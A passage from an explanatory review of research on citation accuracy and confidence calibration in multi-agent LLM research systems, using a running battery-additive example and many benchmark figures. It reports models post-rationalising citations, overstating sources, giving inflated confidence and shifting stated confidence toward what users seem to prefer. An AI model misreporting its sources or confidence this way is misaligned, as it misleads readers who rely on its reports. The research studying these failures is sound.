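| "The additive is a lithium salt." | P3, P2 | 1 | P3: 1, P2: 0 |
| "The additive slows capacity loss." | P1 | 0 | P1: 0 |
| "These results may interest battery makers." | None | 0 | |
| **Whole answer** | 5 | 2/4 = 50% | 3/5 = 60% |

Both passages cited in the opening sentence count as relevant, because the sentence needs P1 for the number of cells and P2 for the number of cycles. P3 alone supports the sentence about lithium salt, and P2 adds nothing.

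The scores depend heavily on how the inference model classifies the sentence with the missing "may". If it classified P1 as supporting that sentence, recall would rise to 75% and precision to 80%, with no change to the answer.

On a set of "how" and "why" questions from Reddit, Gao and colleagues found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 left about half of their sentences without full support. Their scores agreed substantially with human judgements on recall (85.1% accuracy) and moderately on precision (77.6%). Agreement on precision was lower partly because of how the rule treats partial support. If one passage supports a whole sentence and another supports half of it, the rule marks the second as irrelevant, while the human annotators gave it credit.

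An answer can score high on citation recall and precision without being useful. A system that copies out the top search result and cites it gets almost perfect scores on both, which is why ALCE also measures fluency and correctness. Optimising for automatic recall also inflates it. When a program generated four answers to each question and kept the one with the best automatic recall, that score rose by 8.6 points, but human-judged recall rose by only 4.6.

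### How later work changed these measures

Researchers have modified citation recall more often than they have replaced it. One change is to leave out sentences that arguably need no source, such as "These results may interest battery makers". *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) points out that not every statement requires a citation, and later evaluations often start by asking a model whether a sentence needs one. With that step, the battery answer has three sentences to score and a recall of 67%. The same paper redefines precision because the original rule may penalise answers with many citations too harshly.

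Other measures work with smaller units. Schreieder and colleagues describe FActScore, which splits an answer into single facts and checks each one, so that one wrong detail no longer makes a whole sentence fail, and Auto-AIS, which estimates the share of sentences that would pass Rashkin and colleagues' test. General-purpose language models now do much of the judging that specialised inference models used to do. In 2026, Hirsch and colleagues still treat citation recall as the standard measure for research reports, but they use GPT-5 mini as the judge.

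Studies remain difficult to compare. The survey counted 300 different measures, and only two evaluation frameworks, one of them ALCE, appeared in more than one of the surveyed studies. The survey's literature search dates from February 2025, so it misses most of the work on research agents.

### Four tests for a citation

"Is this citation correct?" can mean at least four things, and a citation can pass some of the tests below and fail others.

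| Test | Question | A failure in the battery report | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Is there such a source? | The report cites a trial that nobody ran | Look for the source in the log of retrieved documents |
| Support | Does the source give grounds for the claim? | The report cites a paper on battery recycling | Compare the claim with the source |
| Strength | Does the source justify the claim as worded? | The report cites the pilot study for "slows" | Compare hedges, scope, dates and numbers |
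| Reliance | Did the model use the source to produce the claim? | The model wrote the sentence from its training and then found a study that fits | Change the source and run the model again |

Whether a link opens is only a rough sign of whether the cited source exists, because a paywall can block a real source and an invented address may happen to lead somewhere. Hirsch and colleagues instead compared the addresses in each report with a log of the pages the system had retrieved. This also catches citations to real pages that no agent opened.

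### Most links work, but many do not support the claim

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) audited the citations of 14 models acting as research agents. The models answered 130 questions by searching the web and writing reports with citations. For each citation, software checked whether the link worked. A language model then judged whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence citing it and whether it supported the facts in that sentence. A citation failed the last check if the facts were absent from the page or the judge was uncertain.

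| Model | Link works | Same topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

The share of GPT-5.4's links that worked rounded to 100%, but fewer than half of its citations supported the facts in their sentences. A reader who clicks a few links and sees pages on the right topic would therefore overestimate the citations' reliability.

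Some of these failures may come from how the audit paired sentences with citations. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to all the preceding uncited sentences, including any it wasn't meant to support. The judge was a language model, which Onweller and colleagues calibrated by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions. These choices make the exact percentages uncertain, but they don't explain the wide differences between models that went through the same procedure.

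When Onweller and colleagues raised the maximum number of tool calls, mostly searches and page visits, from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported their facts fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. At least 92% of the cited pages were still on topic. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources. Alternatively, longer searches may lead to more detailed reports, whose specific claims are harder to support. The experiment does not separate these explanations, and it covers only two models.

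### Claims that go further than their sources

An audit of support can miss overstated claims if the judge is too lenient. In *Relevant Is Not Warranted*, the study that reported the plague example, Wang and colleagues built ForceBench, a benchmark of 198 pairs of claims, to test judges for this leniency. Both claims in a pair cite the same passage, but one stays within what the passage says and the other goes slightly further. For example, one passage says New Jersey had nine casinos as of 2019. The careful claim keeps the date, while the stronger one says there are currently nine. In other pairs, the stronger claim turns an association into a cause, "may" into a plain assertion, a finding about children into one about patients in general, or a range into an exact number.

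A good judge should score the careful claim higher than the stronger one. Wang and colleagues count a violation whenever the stronger claim scores the same or higher. They tested Qwen 3.6 Flash, GLM 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 as judges. Across all four, the violation rate was 47.2% when the judges were asked only whether the passage supported the claim, and 24.5% when they were asked whether it justified the claim's full strength.

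The improvement did not depend on telling the judges which kinds of overstatement to look for. A prompt that asked about strength without listing the five kinds also gave 24.5%, while one that listed irrelevant criteria such as fluency gave 50.9%. Under the ordinary prompt, changes from association to cause were the easiest to catch. Changes to numbers, dates and hedges were harder, so a judge would be more likely to miss a change to the "may" in the battery chain.

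A simple count of shared words had violations in only 32.8% of cases, fewer than the models had with the ordinary prompt. This doesn't make counting words a better way to check citations, because the ordinary prompt allowed only three scores (full, partial or no support), which made ties likely, while a word count can produce small differences. Ties are still a problem for a program that has to choose between "may slow" and "slows".

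ForceBench tests judges on passages chosen to invite overstatement, so 47.2% is not the share of overstated citations in real answers. The result still casts doubt on audits that use an ordinary support question. The judge in Onweller and colleagues' audit could pass a claim if the page was merely "consistent" with it, so some overstated claims may have counted as successes. Zhang and colleagues' stricter requirement, that the quotations support every point of a claim, may be one reason strong models scored so low in their test.

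### Did the model rely on the source?

A model can answer from its training and then cite a retrieved page that happens to agree. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalisation. A model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany may cite a page that confirms this or one that only describes Berlin's nightlife. A citation to the confirming page looks the same whether or not the model used the page to answer.

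Under one definition, a citation is faithful if the source was among the retrieved documents, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. Citations that a separate program adds afterwards cannot reliably meet this standard, because the program chooses them without knowing how the model produced the answer. Citations that the model writes itself may or may not meet it.

The experiment used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. The model answered questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, using five Wikipedia passages for each. The researchers then took a short phrase for which the model had cited a document, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document, and ran the model again to see whether it would now cite the altered document for that phrase. The added phrase carried no facts, so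 such a citation would suggest that the model was matching words.

| Document that received the phrase | How often the model cited it for the phrase |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A document that the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A document that the model had cited for something else | 55% |

These percentages cover only the cases in which the model repeated the original statement in the second run, which happened 63–70% of the time.

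The paper's abstract presents the 57% as the share of citations that are unfaithful, but it is the rate at which a planted phrase attracted a citation. The rate in ordinary use could be much lower, because most documents don't end with a stray copy of the answer. The relevant documents also discussed the topic of the question, so the model may have had other reasons to cite them. Cohere's procedure had the model choose which documents to cite, write an answer without citations and then write it again with them. A model that cites in a single pass might behave differently. Wallat and colleagues describe the test as preliminary and call for work on more models.

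Whether the model relied on the source it cites matters more for some uses of a citation than for others. An engineer who wants to know whether the additive works can use any source that supports the claim, even one the model found after writing it. But if the journal retracts the pilot study, she may want to remove everything in the report that depended on it. If the citations are not faithful, a search for sentences that cite the study may miss some that relied on it and include others that did not.

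### When the answer becomes another agent's source

All these measures start from a source and an answer. In their survey of agent traces, Wang and colleagues observe that attribution research usually takes the source as given, although in a chain of agents the source may be another agent's output.

Suppose the summariser in the battery chain cites P1 for "The additive slows capacity loss". The label P1 refers to a passage in the summariser's own list. If the memory agent stores the sentence without that list, the label no longer identifies a passage, and the next agent may drop it. The report writer might then cite the memory entry, because that is what it read. That citation would pass all four tests, since the entry exists, contains the same sentence at the same strength and was the basis for the report. But a reader who follows it will not learn that the evidence comes from 24 cells.

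The report writer could instead copy the citation to the pilot study. The reader can then find the original evidence, but the report writer has cited a paper it never opened. If the summariser misread the study, the citation makes the error look like the study's own finding.

Hirsch and colleagues looked for such failures in three open-source research systems: AI-Q from Nvidia, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In each, searchers condense web pages, researchers write notes with citations and an orchestrator produces the final report. MS-Agent also has a reporter that writes the chapters. The method checks each agent against its own inputs and sorts errors into four types:

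- **Hallucination:** the agent's inputs do not fully support the sentence.
- **Uncited input reliance:** the sentence depends on an input that had no citation.
- **Uncited output:** the input had a citation, but the agent left it out.
- **Insufficient citations:** the agent kept some of the citations that the sentence needs but lost others.

If an agent passes, the method moves back to the agent that supplied its text. A report writer that accurately repeated "slows" along with its citation would pass, and the method would find the error at the summariser. The test covered 20 research tasks. On a sample of 50 sentences, the automatic labels matched human annotators' labels 76% of the time.

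| System | Citation recall of final reports | Errors traced to the orchestrator | Errors that were hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | About 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | About 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

In AI-Q and MS-Agent, most errors in the final reports were lost or incomplete citations rather than invented content. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the ID numbers of the reporter's notes instead of the web pages behind them, like the report writer that cites the memory entry. TrajectoryKit, which uses a smaller model throughout, more often invented a statistic and cited a real source that did not contain it.

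The orchestrator's large share of the errors may partly reflect how they were traced. Tracing starts at the final report and stops at the first failing agent it reaches, so an orchestrator error can hide an earlier one. AI-Q's researcher agents made mistakes in 70.8% of their sampled sentences, compared with 30.9% for its orchestrator. The 84.7% measures how often the last hand-off failed, and earlier hand-offs may have failed too.

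Agents that condensed a single document did much better, making mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of cases. Hirsch and colleagues therefore replaced the researchers' notes in AI-Q with verbatim snippets from the pages that the notes cited. On 50 questions, citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%, and report quality barely changed. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised recall by about the same amount. Each recall figure has a standard error of three to four points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

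*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026), a position paper, goes further, arguing that research agents should link every key claim to specific evidence and keep contradictions visible. The snippets are a small step in that direction because they give the orchestrator the source's own words. Passing a pointer to the stored document could do the same without copying the text again.

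## How reliable is the confidence an agent attaches to a claim?

A citation points readers to the evidence for a claim but doesn't show how likely the claim is to be true. To show that, the agent or the software around it has to produce a confidence value, such as 0.9. There are four common ways to produce one, and they can give very different values for the same claim.

### Four ways to obtain a number

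A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token and picking one. Software can use these probabilities as a measure of confidence. On a multiple-choice question, it compares the probabilities of the letters A to D. Free-form answers are harder, because their probability depends on the wording as well as the claim. A model that almost always answers that the additive works could still split its probability between "slows capacity loss" and "reduces fading". One way to avoid this problem is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of the token "True".

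Software can also run the same question through a model several times and measure how much the answers agree. One such measure, semantic entropy, first groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, as "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" do in reply to the same question. In its simplest form, if a share pᵢ of the answers falls in group i, the entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. Suppose ten runs of a question about the battery additive give "slows capacity loss" six times, "no effect" three times and "speeds it up" once. The entropy is then about 0.90, compared with 0 if all ten agree. Low entropy means the answers are stable, but they can still be wrong. For example, a model that learned a false date in training may repeat it in every run.

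The easiest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. The model generates this score as text, so it may not match the token probabilities. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey with experiments, reports that stated scores tend to be high and rounded, and can shift towards what the other party in the conversation seems to prefer.

Finally, developers can train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations (the internal values it computes to produce each token). They train it on answers they have already marked right or wrong. Lin and colleagues found no study of whether a probe trained on factual questions also works on actions in long tasks that use tools.

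| Method | Extra computation | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Almost none | The probability of each token |
| Agreement among k samples | About k times the cost of one answer | Text only |
| Stated number | A few more words | Text only |
| Probe | Little in use, but training requires marked answers | The model's activations |

Most commercial interfaces provide neither token probabilities nor activations, as Matsnev (2026) notes in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*. Sampling works through any interface, but ten samples at each of 50 steps would take 500 model calls. Some steps also can't be repeated safely. For example, resampling a step that sends an email would send it again. Developers who build agents on commercial models therefore often have to rely on the confidence number the model states.

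### Calibration, the Brier score and AUROC

To measure how far scores are from being calibrated (a share p of the claims with confidence p being true), researchers usually sort claims into bins by confidence. In each bin they take the difference between the average confidence and the share of true claims, and then they average these differences:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share true in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

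n_b is the number of claims in bin b, and N is the total number of claims. The expected calibration error (ECE) depends partly on the choice of bins.

The Brier score doesn't use bins. It is the average squared difference between each claim's confidence and its outcome, with true claims counted as 1 and false ones as 0. Lower is better. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is what chance would give.

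Suppose an agent states ten claims with 0.9 confidence each, and seven are true. The calibration gap is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. Each true claim adds (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 to the Brier total and each false one adds (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81, so the Brier score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25. If the agent had stated 0.7 for every claim, the score would be (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. The difference of 0.04 is the square of the calibration gap.

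| Confidence in the ten claims | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for all | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 for all | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 for the seven true, 0.85 for the three false | 0.29 | 0.22 | 1 |

The scores in the bottom row rank the claims perfectly but have the worst calibration. A program could accept everything above 0.9 and make no mistakes, but a reader who took 0.85 as a probability would expect most of the false claims to be true. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure calibration. Giving every claim a score of 0.7 would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone decide which claims to check.

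Developers can often repair calibration by fitting a curve that converts stated scores into observed success rates. The curve normally preserves the order of the scores, so it can't fix cases where incorrect claims score higher than correct ones.

Good calibration across a whole dataset also doesn't guarantee that a method ranks the answers to a single question well. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes work in which methods with good overall calibration often struggled to separate right from wrong lines of reasoning about the same problem. An orchestrator has to make this distinction when it chooses between two subagents' answers.

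### Which method works best?

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, tested 23 versions of open models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among ten samples, then hedges that the researchers had converted to probabilities. Stated percentages were the worst calibrated and tended to be multiples of five. Confidence expressed in words or percentages sometimes fell below 25%, the expected accuracy of a random guess among four options.

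The ranking changed in a smaller test without answer options, where the average token probability had a calibration error of 0.537 and hedges had an error of 0.490. Both results are poor, because a program that gave every answer a confidence of 0.5 would have an error of at most 0.5.

Instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, had mixed effects. It generally made token probabilities and sampling better at separating right answers from wrong ones but worsened their calibration, while it improved the calibration of hedges and stated percentages. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the strongest commercial systems. Those systems can also be badly calibrated. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reports calibration errors of up to 44% among five commercial models.

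### Do a model's hedges track its confidence?

A model's hedges could be informative even if it used them in unusual ways, as long as it used them consistently. If it wrote "perhaps" whenever it was 80% confident, a reader who knew this could infer its confidence from the word. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested 13 models on 11 datasets for this consistency.

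Liu and Cohan told each model to use at most one hedge per sentence when it was uncertain. To measure the model's confidence in a sentence, they sampled more answers to the same question and had another model judge which answers contradicted the sentence. If two out of ten did, the confidence was 0.8. They then calculated the average confidence for the sentences containing each hedge.

These averages were fairly accurate on new questions from the same dataset, missing the measured confidence by 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. On other datasets the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29, with GPT-5's rising from 0.11 to 0.26. Different hedges also had similar averages. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of these averages was typically only 8% to 29% of their mean, so a reader learns little from seeing one hedge instead of another.

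Most models seemed to keep their hedges in a similar order across datasets, partly because the analysis counted "no hedge" as one of the options. Without that option, the rank correlation (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones) fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but barely changed for the small Qwen3-1.7B. For most models, whether a sentence contained a hedge was more informative than which hedge it contained.

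The averages would also bunch together if a model had high measured confidence in most of its sentences. Liu and Cohan point out that confidence generally ranged from 0 to 1, but that range doesn't show how often low values occurred. Their measure also captures consistency rather than truth, so a hedge could match the measured confidence and still mislead readers about the facts.

### What readers take a hedge to mean

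Terranova and colleagues also studied how readers interpret hedges. They used GPT-5 mini to write answers with varying degrees of certainty, then selected 80 in each of seven languages. Between seven and ten native speakers per language gave lower and upper bounds for the AI's apparent confidence that each answer was correct. The average interval was 23 percentage points wide in English, 22 in Italian and 29 in Hindi.

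Real readers may disagree more than this, because the researchers excluded annotators who gave very low values to strong expressions or very high values to weak ones. Among the remaining annotators, Japanese speakers gave lower values to high-certainty expressions than speakers of most other languages. Some of that difference may come from GPT-5 mini's wording in each language.

Older studies found even wider variation. Ulmer and colleagues report that people use and interpret "possible" to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also take "possible" to mean a higher probability when it describes a severe condition such as deafness than when it describes an equally common but milder one such as insomnia.

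In a chain, the reader of a hedge is often another model. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models converted probability words to numbers much as people do, except that their prior beliefs about the statement distorted the numbers. An agent that already doubts a claim about battery additives might therefore read "probably" as a lower probability than the writer intended.

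### From 0.6 to "probably" and back

Suppose one agent gives the battery claim a confidence of 0.6, a second replaces the number with "probably", and a third has to convert the word back into a number. The second agent might also have written "probably" for 0.75, so the third cannot recover the original value. If the third chooses 0.7 and has instructions to accept claims above 0.65, it will accept this one, although no agent has added evidence.

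The average harm from such a shift can be small. If 60% of claims given a confidence of 0.6 are true, reading that confidence as 0.7 raises the expected Brier score only from 0.24 to 0.25. Most of the harm comes from claims that the shift moves across a threshold.

Published tables for converting words like "likely" into numbers don't give one correct value for each word. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) combines several studies of human readers. In one, "likely" has a mean of 0.72, while in another the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.55 to 0.85. If all the agents used the same table, confidence would not drift up or down as they passed a claim along, but 0.6 and 0.75 could still be converted to the same word.

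"Probably" also leaves out how firm the estimate is. A probability of 60% might come from a study of 24 cells or of thousands. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested whether nine models could express both the probability and its firmness. They gave each model 100 probability estimates, as if from a forecasting program, and asked it to choose one of seven words for how likely the event was and one of seven phrases for how certain the forecast was. A score of 1 meant the model used all the options in the right order.

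GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but only 0.37 for certainty, where no model scored above 0.40. Telling the models the exact values behind the estimates did not help. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble choosing the words rather than analysing the numbers.

The certainty scores depend on how certainty is measured, however. GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57 when the researchers judged certainty by the variance of the estimates. The score also penalised models for leaving options unused, but even the most scattered set of estimates came from a distribution with a standard deviation of about 0.07, so a careful writer might reasonably never call any of these forecasts "completely uncertain".

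Passing the number along avoids these conversions, but it can make the estimate look more precise than it is. A reader may take 0.6 as a measurement when the model only produced a round figure. A record can keep the number and the method behind it for later agents, and the agent that writes for people can choose how to word it.

### What changes for agents

Researchers designed most confidence methods for a single question with a single answer. An agent also depends on searches, tools, stored notes and other agents, and any of these can be wrong. Lin and colleagues classify 120 papers by the source of the doubt, the method and the stage of the agent's work. They distinguish five sources of doubt and match each with a response.

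| Source of doubt | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | "Is the additive any good?" could be about cost or battery life | Ask the user |
| Missing knowledge | The model's training included nothing about the additive | Retrieve documents or refer the question to someone else |
| Tools and environment | A search returns two trials with opposite results | Check another source |
| Accumulated error | An early misreading of "24" affects every later step | Go back and plan again |
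| Other agents | Two agents agree because they share a mistake | Weigh their claims and keep dissenting views |

Neither a model's token probabilities nor a probe of its activations can show that a database is out of date, so the agent has to check the database. The methods in the survey include five families from work on single answers and three specific to agents. The agent-specific methods combine doubt across steps, decide when to stop or ask for help, or use uncertainty in training. Sampling applied to retrieval was the most common pairing of method and stage, with 18 papers. Few methods were designed specifically for doubt about stored memories.

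Separating the sources of uncertainty can improve what an agent does. Matsnev had agents report both their confidence in the next action and their doubt about whether the request was complete at each step. In half the tasks, the request lacked necessary details. Across five models in a simulated household, F1 was 73% higher with two scores than with a single confidence score. F1 here combines how often agents asked for clarification when they should and how often they avoided asking when they shouldn't. The two-score method also forced the agent to ask whenever its doubt about the request passed a fixed threshold, so some of the gain may come from that rule.

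Calibration is also harder to measure for agents. Computing ECE, the Brier score or AUROC requires knowing which outputs were right, but a single step often has no known right answer. Opening an irrelevant paper, for example, may look like a mistake until its reference list leads to the right one. Lin and colleagues avoid this problem by asking the agent at every step how likely it is to complete the whole task, then comparing each forecast with the final outcome.

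### Overconfidence late in a task

They tested this on two kinds of task. Agents had up to six steps to answer each of 300 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several documents, and up to 50 steps for each task in ALFWorld, a simulated household. The gaps below are the average forecast minus the actual success rate, so positive values mean overconfidence.

| Model and task | Success rate | Gap at early steps | Gap at late steps |
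|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 65.7% | −0.10 | +0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 71.7% | +0.25 | +0.61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51.4% | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 31.7% | +0.30 | +0.83 |

All four agents became more overconfident in the late steps. Only unfinished runs reach those steps, and these runs fail more often, but the agents did not lower their forecasts enough to reflect this. Gemini was more accurate than Qwen on the same questions but worse calibrated, although Gemini's figure for the late steps comes from only 13 forecasts.

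A single average can hide underconfidence in early forecasts and overconfidence in late ones. For Qwen on HotpotQA, the two partly cancelled, giving an overall calibration error of 0.125. Fitting one correction to all the forecasts cut that error to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged.

The researchers also compared the agents' forecasts with a simple formula that used only the number of steps taken so far. In ALFWorld, where failing runs tend to be longer, the formula was much better at separating successful runs from failed ones. Its AUROC was 0.755 for Qwen's runs and 0.768 for Llama's, while the agents' own forecasts scored 0.533 and 0.293. Llama's forecasts scored below chance because they tended to be higher in runs that failed. On HotpotQA, Gemini's forecasts ranked runs better than the step count did, so the result depends on the task and model.

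ALFWorld also includes a planning program that calculates the distance to the goal, so the researchers could mark a step as wrong if it increased that distance. At the first wrong step, Qwen's average confidence in its action was 0.86 and Llama's was 0.84. Only 10% of Qwen's runs with an error and 8% of Llama's went on to succeed. Across all steps, though, both models' confidence in their actions was too low, even late in the run, when their forecasts for the whole task were far too high. A single "confidence" field could therefore be too high or too low.

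These results come from three open models and one frontier model, and the frontier model attempted only the short task. Stronger models may do better over 50 steps. The forecasts are also about whether an agent will complete a task, which is close to whether a claim is true in HotpotQA but not in a simulated household.

### Copying a bad number

Suppose the reading agent in the battery chain gives a confidence of 0.9 to claims that are true 70% of the time. Its note is then overconfident by 0.2, and if every later agent copies the number exactly, the report will be too.

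Copying the number exactly makes the error easier to correct. If the record also shows which model produced the number, how, and at what step, someone who knows how often similar claims were true can replace 0.9 with 0.7. This may not take much data. On HotpotQA, Lin and colleagues found that a correction based on 25 runs with known outcomes improved calibration in about three quarters of their trials, and one based on 200 runs did so almost every time. The correction did not improve the ranking of runs by confidence, so an engineer reading ten claims at 0.7 would expect about three to be false but wouldn't know which.

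## Where are sources and hedges lost when one agent hands work to another?

Few hand-offs copy a claim and its number exactly. A claim can lose its source or its hedge when an agent turns several options into one action, summarises a text, writes a memory or passes on another agent's reply. Researchers have tested summarising on thousands of texts, but their tests of the other three are much smaller.

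### Commitment: the options that nearly won

Suppose the reading agent is choosing between two queries to find trials of the battery additive. The search tool receives the same query whether the agent gave it a probability of 99% or 51%.

Shi and colleagues trace confidence laundering to this feature of interfaces. A tool call needs a name and arguments, a search engine needs a query, and a data field needs a value. None of them has a place for the options that nearly won. In their notation, an agent has a probability distribution π over possible outputs, and the interface applies a function Φ that turns π into a single output. They give an example with three search queries:

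| State of the agent | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Entropy | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.23 | Query 1 |
| Torn | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 1.10 | Query 1 |

An entropy of 1.10 is about the maximum for three options. The output is a single query, so its entropy is 0 in both cases. If the next agent computes a risk score from the output alone, it must get the same score both times. Shi and colleagues therefore distinguish between receiving the first agent's doubt and estimating the risk from scratch.

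This reasoning holds for an agent that sees only the output. An agent that also has the original question could generate its own queries and find that several are plausible, although this would repeat work. A near-tie may also be harmless, since "battery additive trial" and "trial of battery additive" could split the probability evenly and return the same pages.

The loss matters more when the options differ in meaning. In another of their examples, a user asks where the composer of the soundtrack for *The Dark Knight* was born, but the film had two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard. If an agent settles on Zimmer and passes on "Hans Zimmer composed the soundtrack", the next agent has no sign that there was a second composer.

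### Attaching the model's internal state

Shi and colleagues propose sending some of the model's internal state along with its output. The relevant part is what they call "latent uncertainty", signs of doubt in the model's activations that do not appear in its text. The lightest version uses a probe to turn the activations into a risk score. A richer version converts them into a few vectors that software adds to the next model's input. The fullest version passes part of the internal state directly.

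To test the idea, they had Qwen-1.5B, a small open model, answer each HotpotQA question 20 times by searching the web. They labelled a question "uncertain" if the semantic entropy of the answers was high. A receiving program then had to predict this label from one of four messages.

| Message | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and an uncertainty score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
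| Answer and a description of the doubt in words | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and information from the activations | 0.874 | 89.3% |

The activations clearly contained information that the answer did not. But the test does not show that a single score is too crude, because each label came from a single number, the semantic entropy. If the sender had passed that number on, the receiver could have reproduced every label. The practical advantage of activations is that the model computes them anyway, whereas calculating the entropy takes 20 runs.

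The accuracy figures are also less impressive than they look. In a related analysis, 79% of the 600 questions were uncertain under a strict definition. If the main test had a similar share of uncertain labels, a program that always answered "uncertain" would have matched the accuracy achieved with the description in words. AUROC avoids this problem. More importantly, the receiver only predicted a label and did not decide whether to search again or ask for help, so the result does not show that the extra information leads to better decisions.

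Shi and colleagues acknowledge drawbacks in access, compatibility and interpretability. The sender's developer needs the activations, which most commercial interfaces do not provide. A receiving model generally can't use another model's vectors unless someone trains a converter. Replacing a model could also make any vectors stored in memory useless. People can't read the vectors either, so Shi and colleagues recommend adding a readable summary.

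Words are the more practical choice for a chain that mixes models from several companies, because they work through any interface. The description in words also did much better on AUROC than the answer alone. An agent could also list its runner-up options with their estimated shares. In the example with three queries, that list would preserve everything that Φ discards.

### Summaries that claim more than the study

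A summariser has to leave things out, and the details that limit a finding are easy to cut. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts, half of them from medical journals, and 100 full medical articles.

They counted a text's conclusion as "generalised" if it did at least one of three things:

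- described a whole category without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective";
- reported a result in the present tense, which extends it beyond the people studied;
- recommended an action.

One abstract, for example, reported that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B rewrote this as a claim that the drug is "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It dropped the weekly dosing, the placebo comparison and the 26-week period, and extended the conclusion to safety.

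Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many summaries had one when the prompt simply requested a summary, and when it also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
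| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

The study's best-known result, obtained by subtracting the 20 originals, is an overgeneralisation rate of 26% to 73% for DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, depending on the model and the request. The Claude models' summaries stayed closest to the originals and did not differ significantly from the abstracts.

Asking for accuracy made things worse overall, multiplying the odds of a generalised conclusion by 1.90 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26), although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may make them more likely, much as people told not to think of an elephant think of one, but they did not test this explanation. They used only one wording, so the result may not apply to other requests for care. Naming the details to keep, such as the sample size and the tense, might work better.

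Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 reduced the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%. Many chat applications do not let users change this setting, but developers who build chains often can.

Human summarisers did better on the full articles. Experts had summarised the same 100 articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, and their summaries were not significantly more general than the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The ratio between the percentages of summaries with such a conclusion would be smaller. If 20% of the experts' summaries had one, about 55% of the models' would. The comparison covers GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. The human authors were specialists writing for other specialists, and press officers might have done worse.

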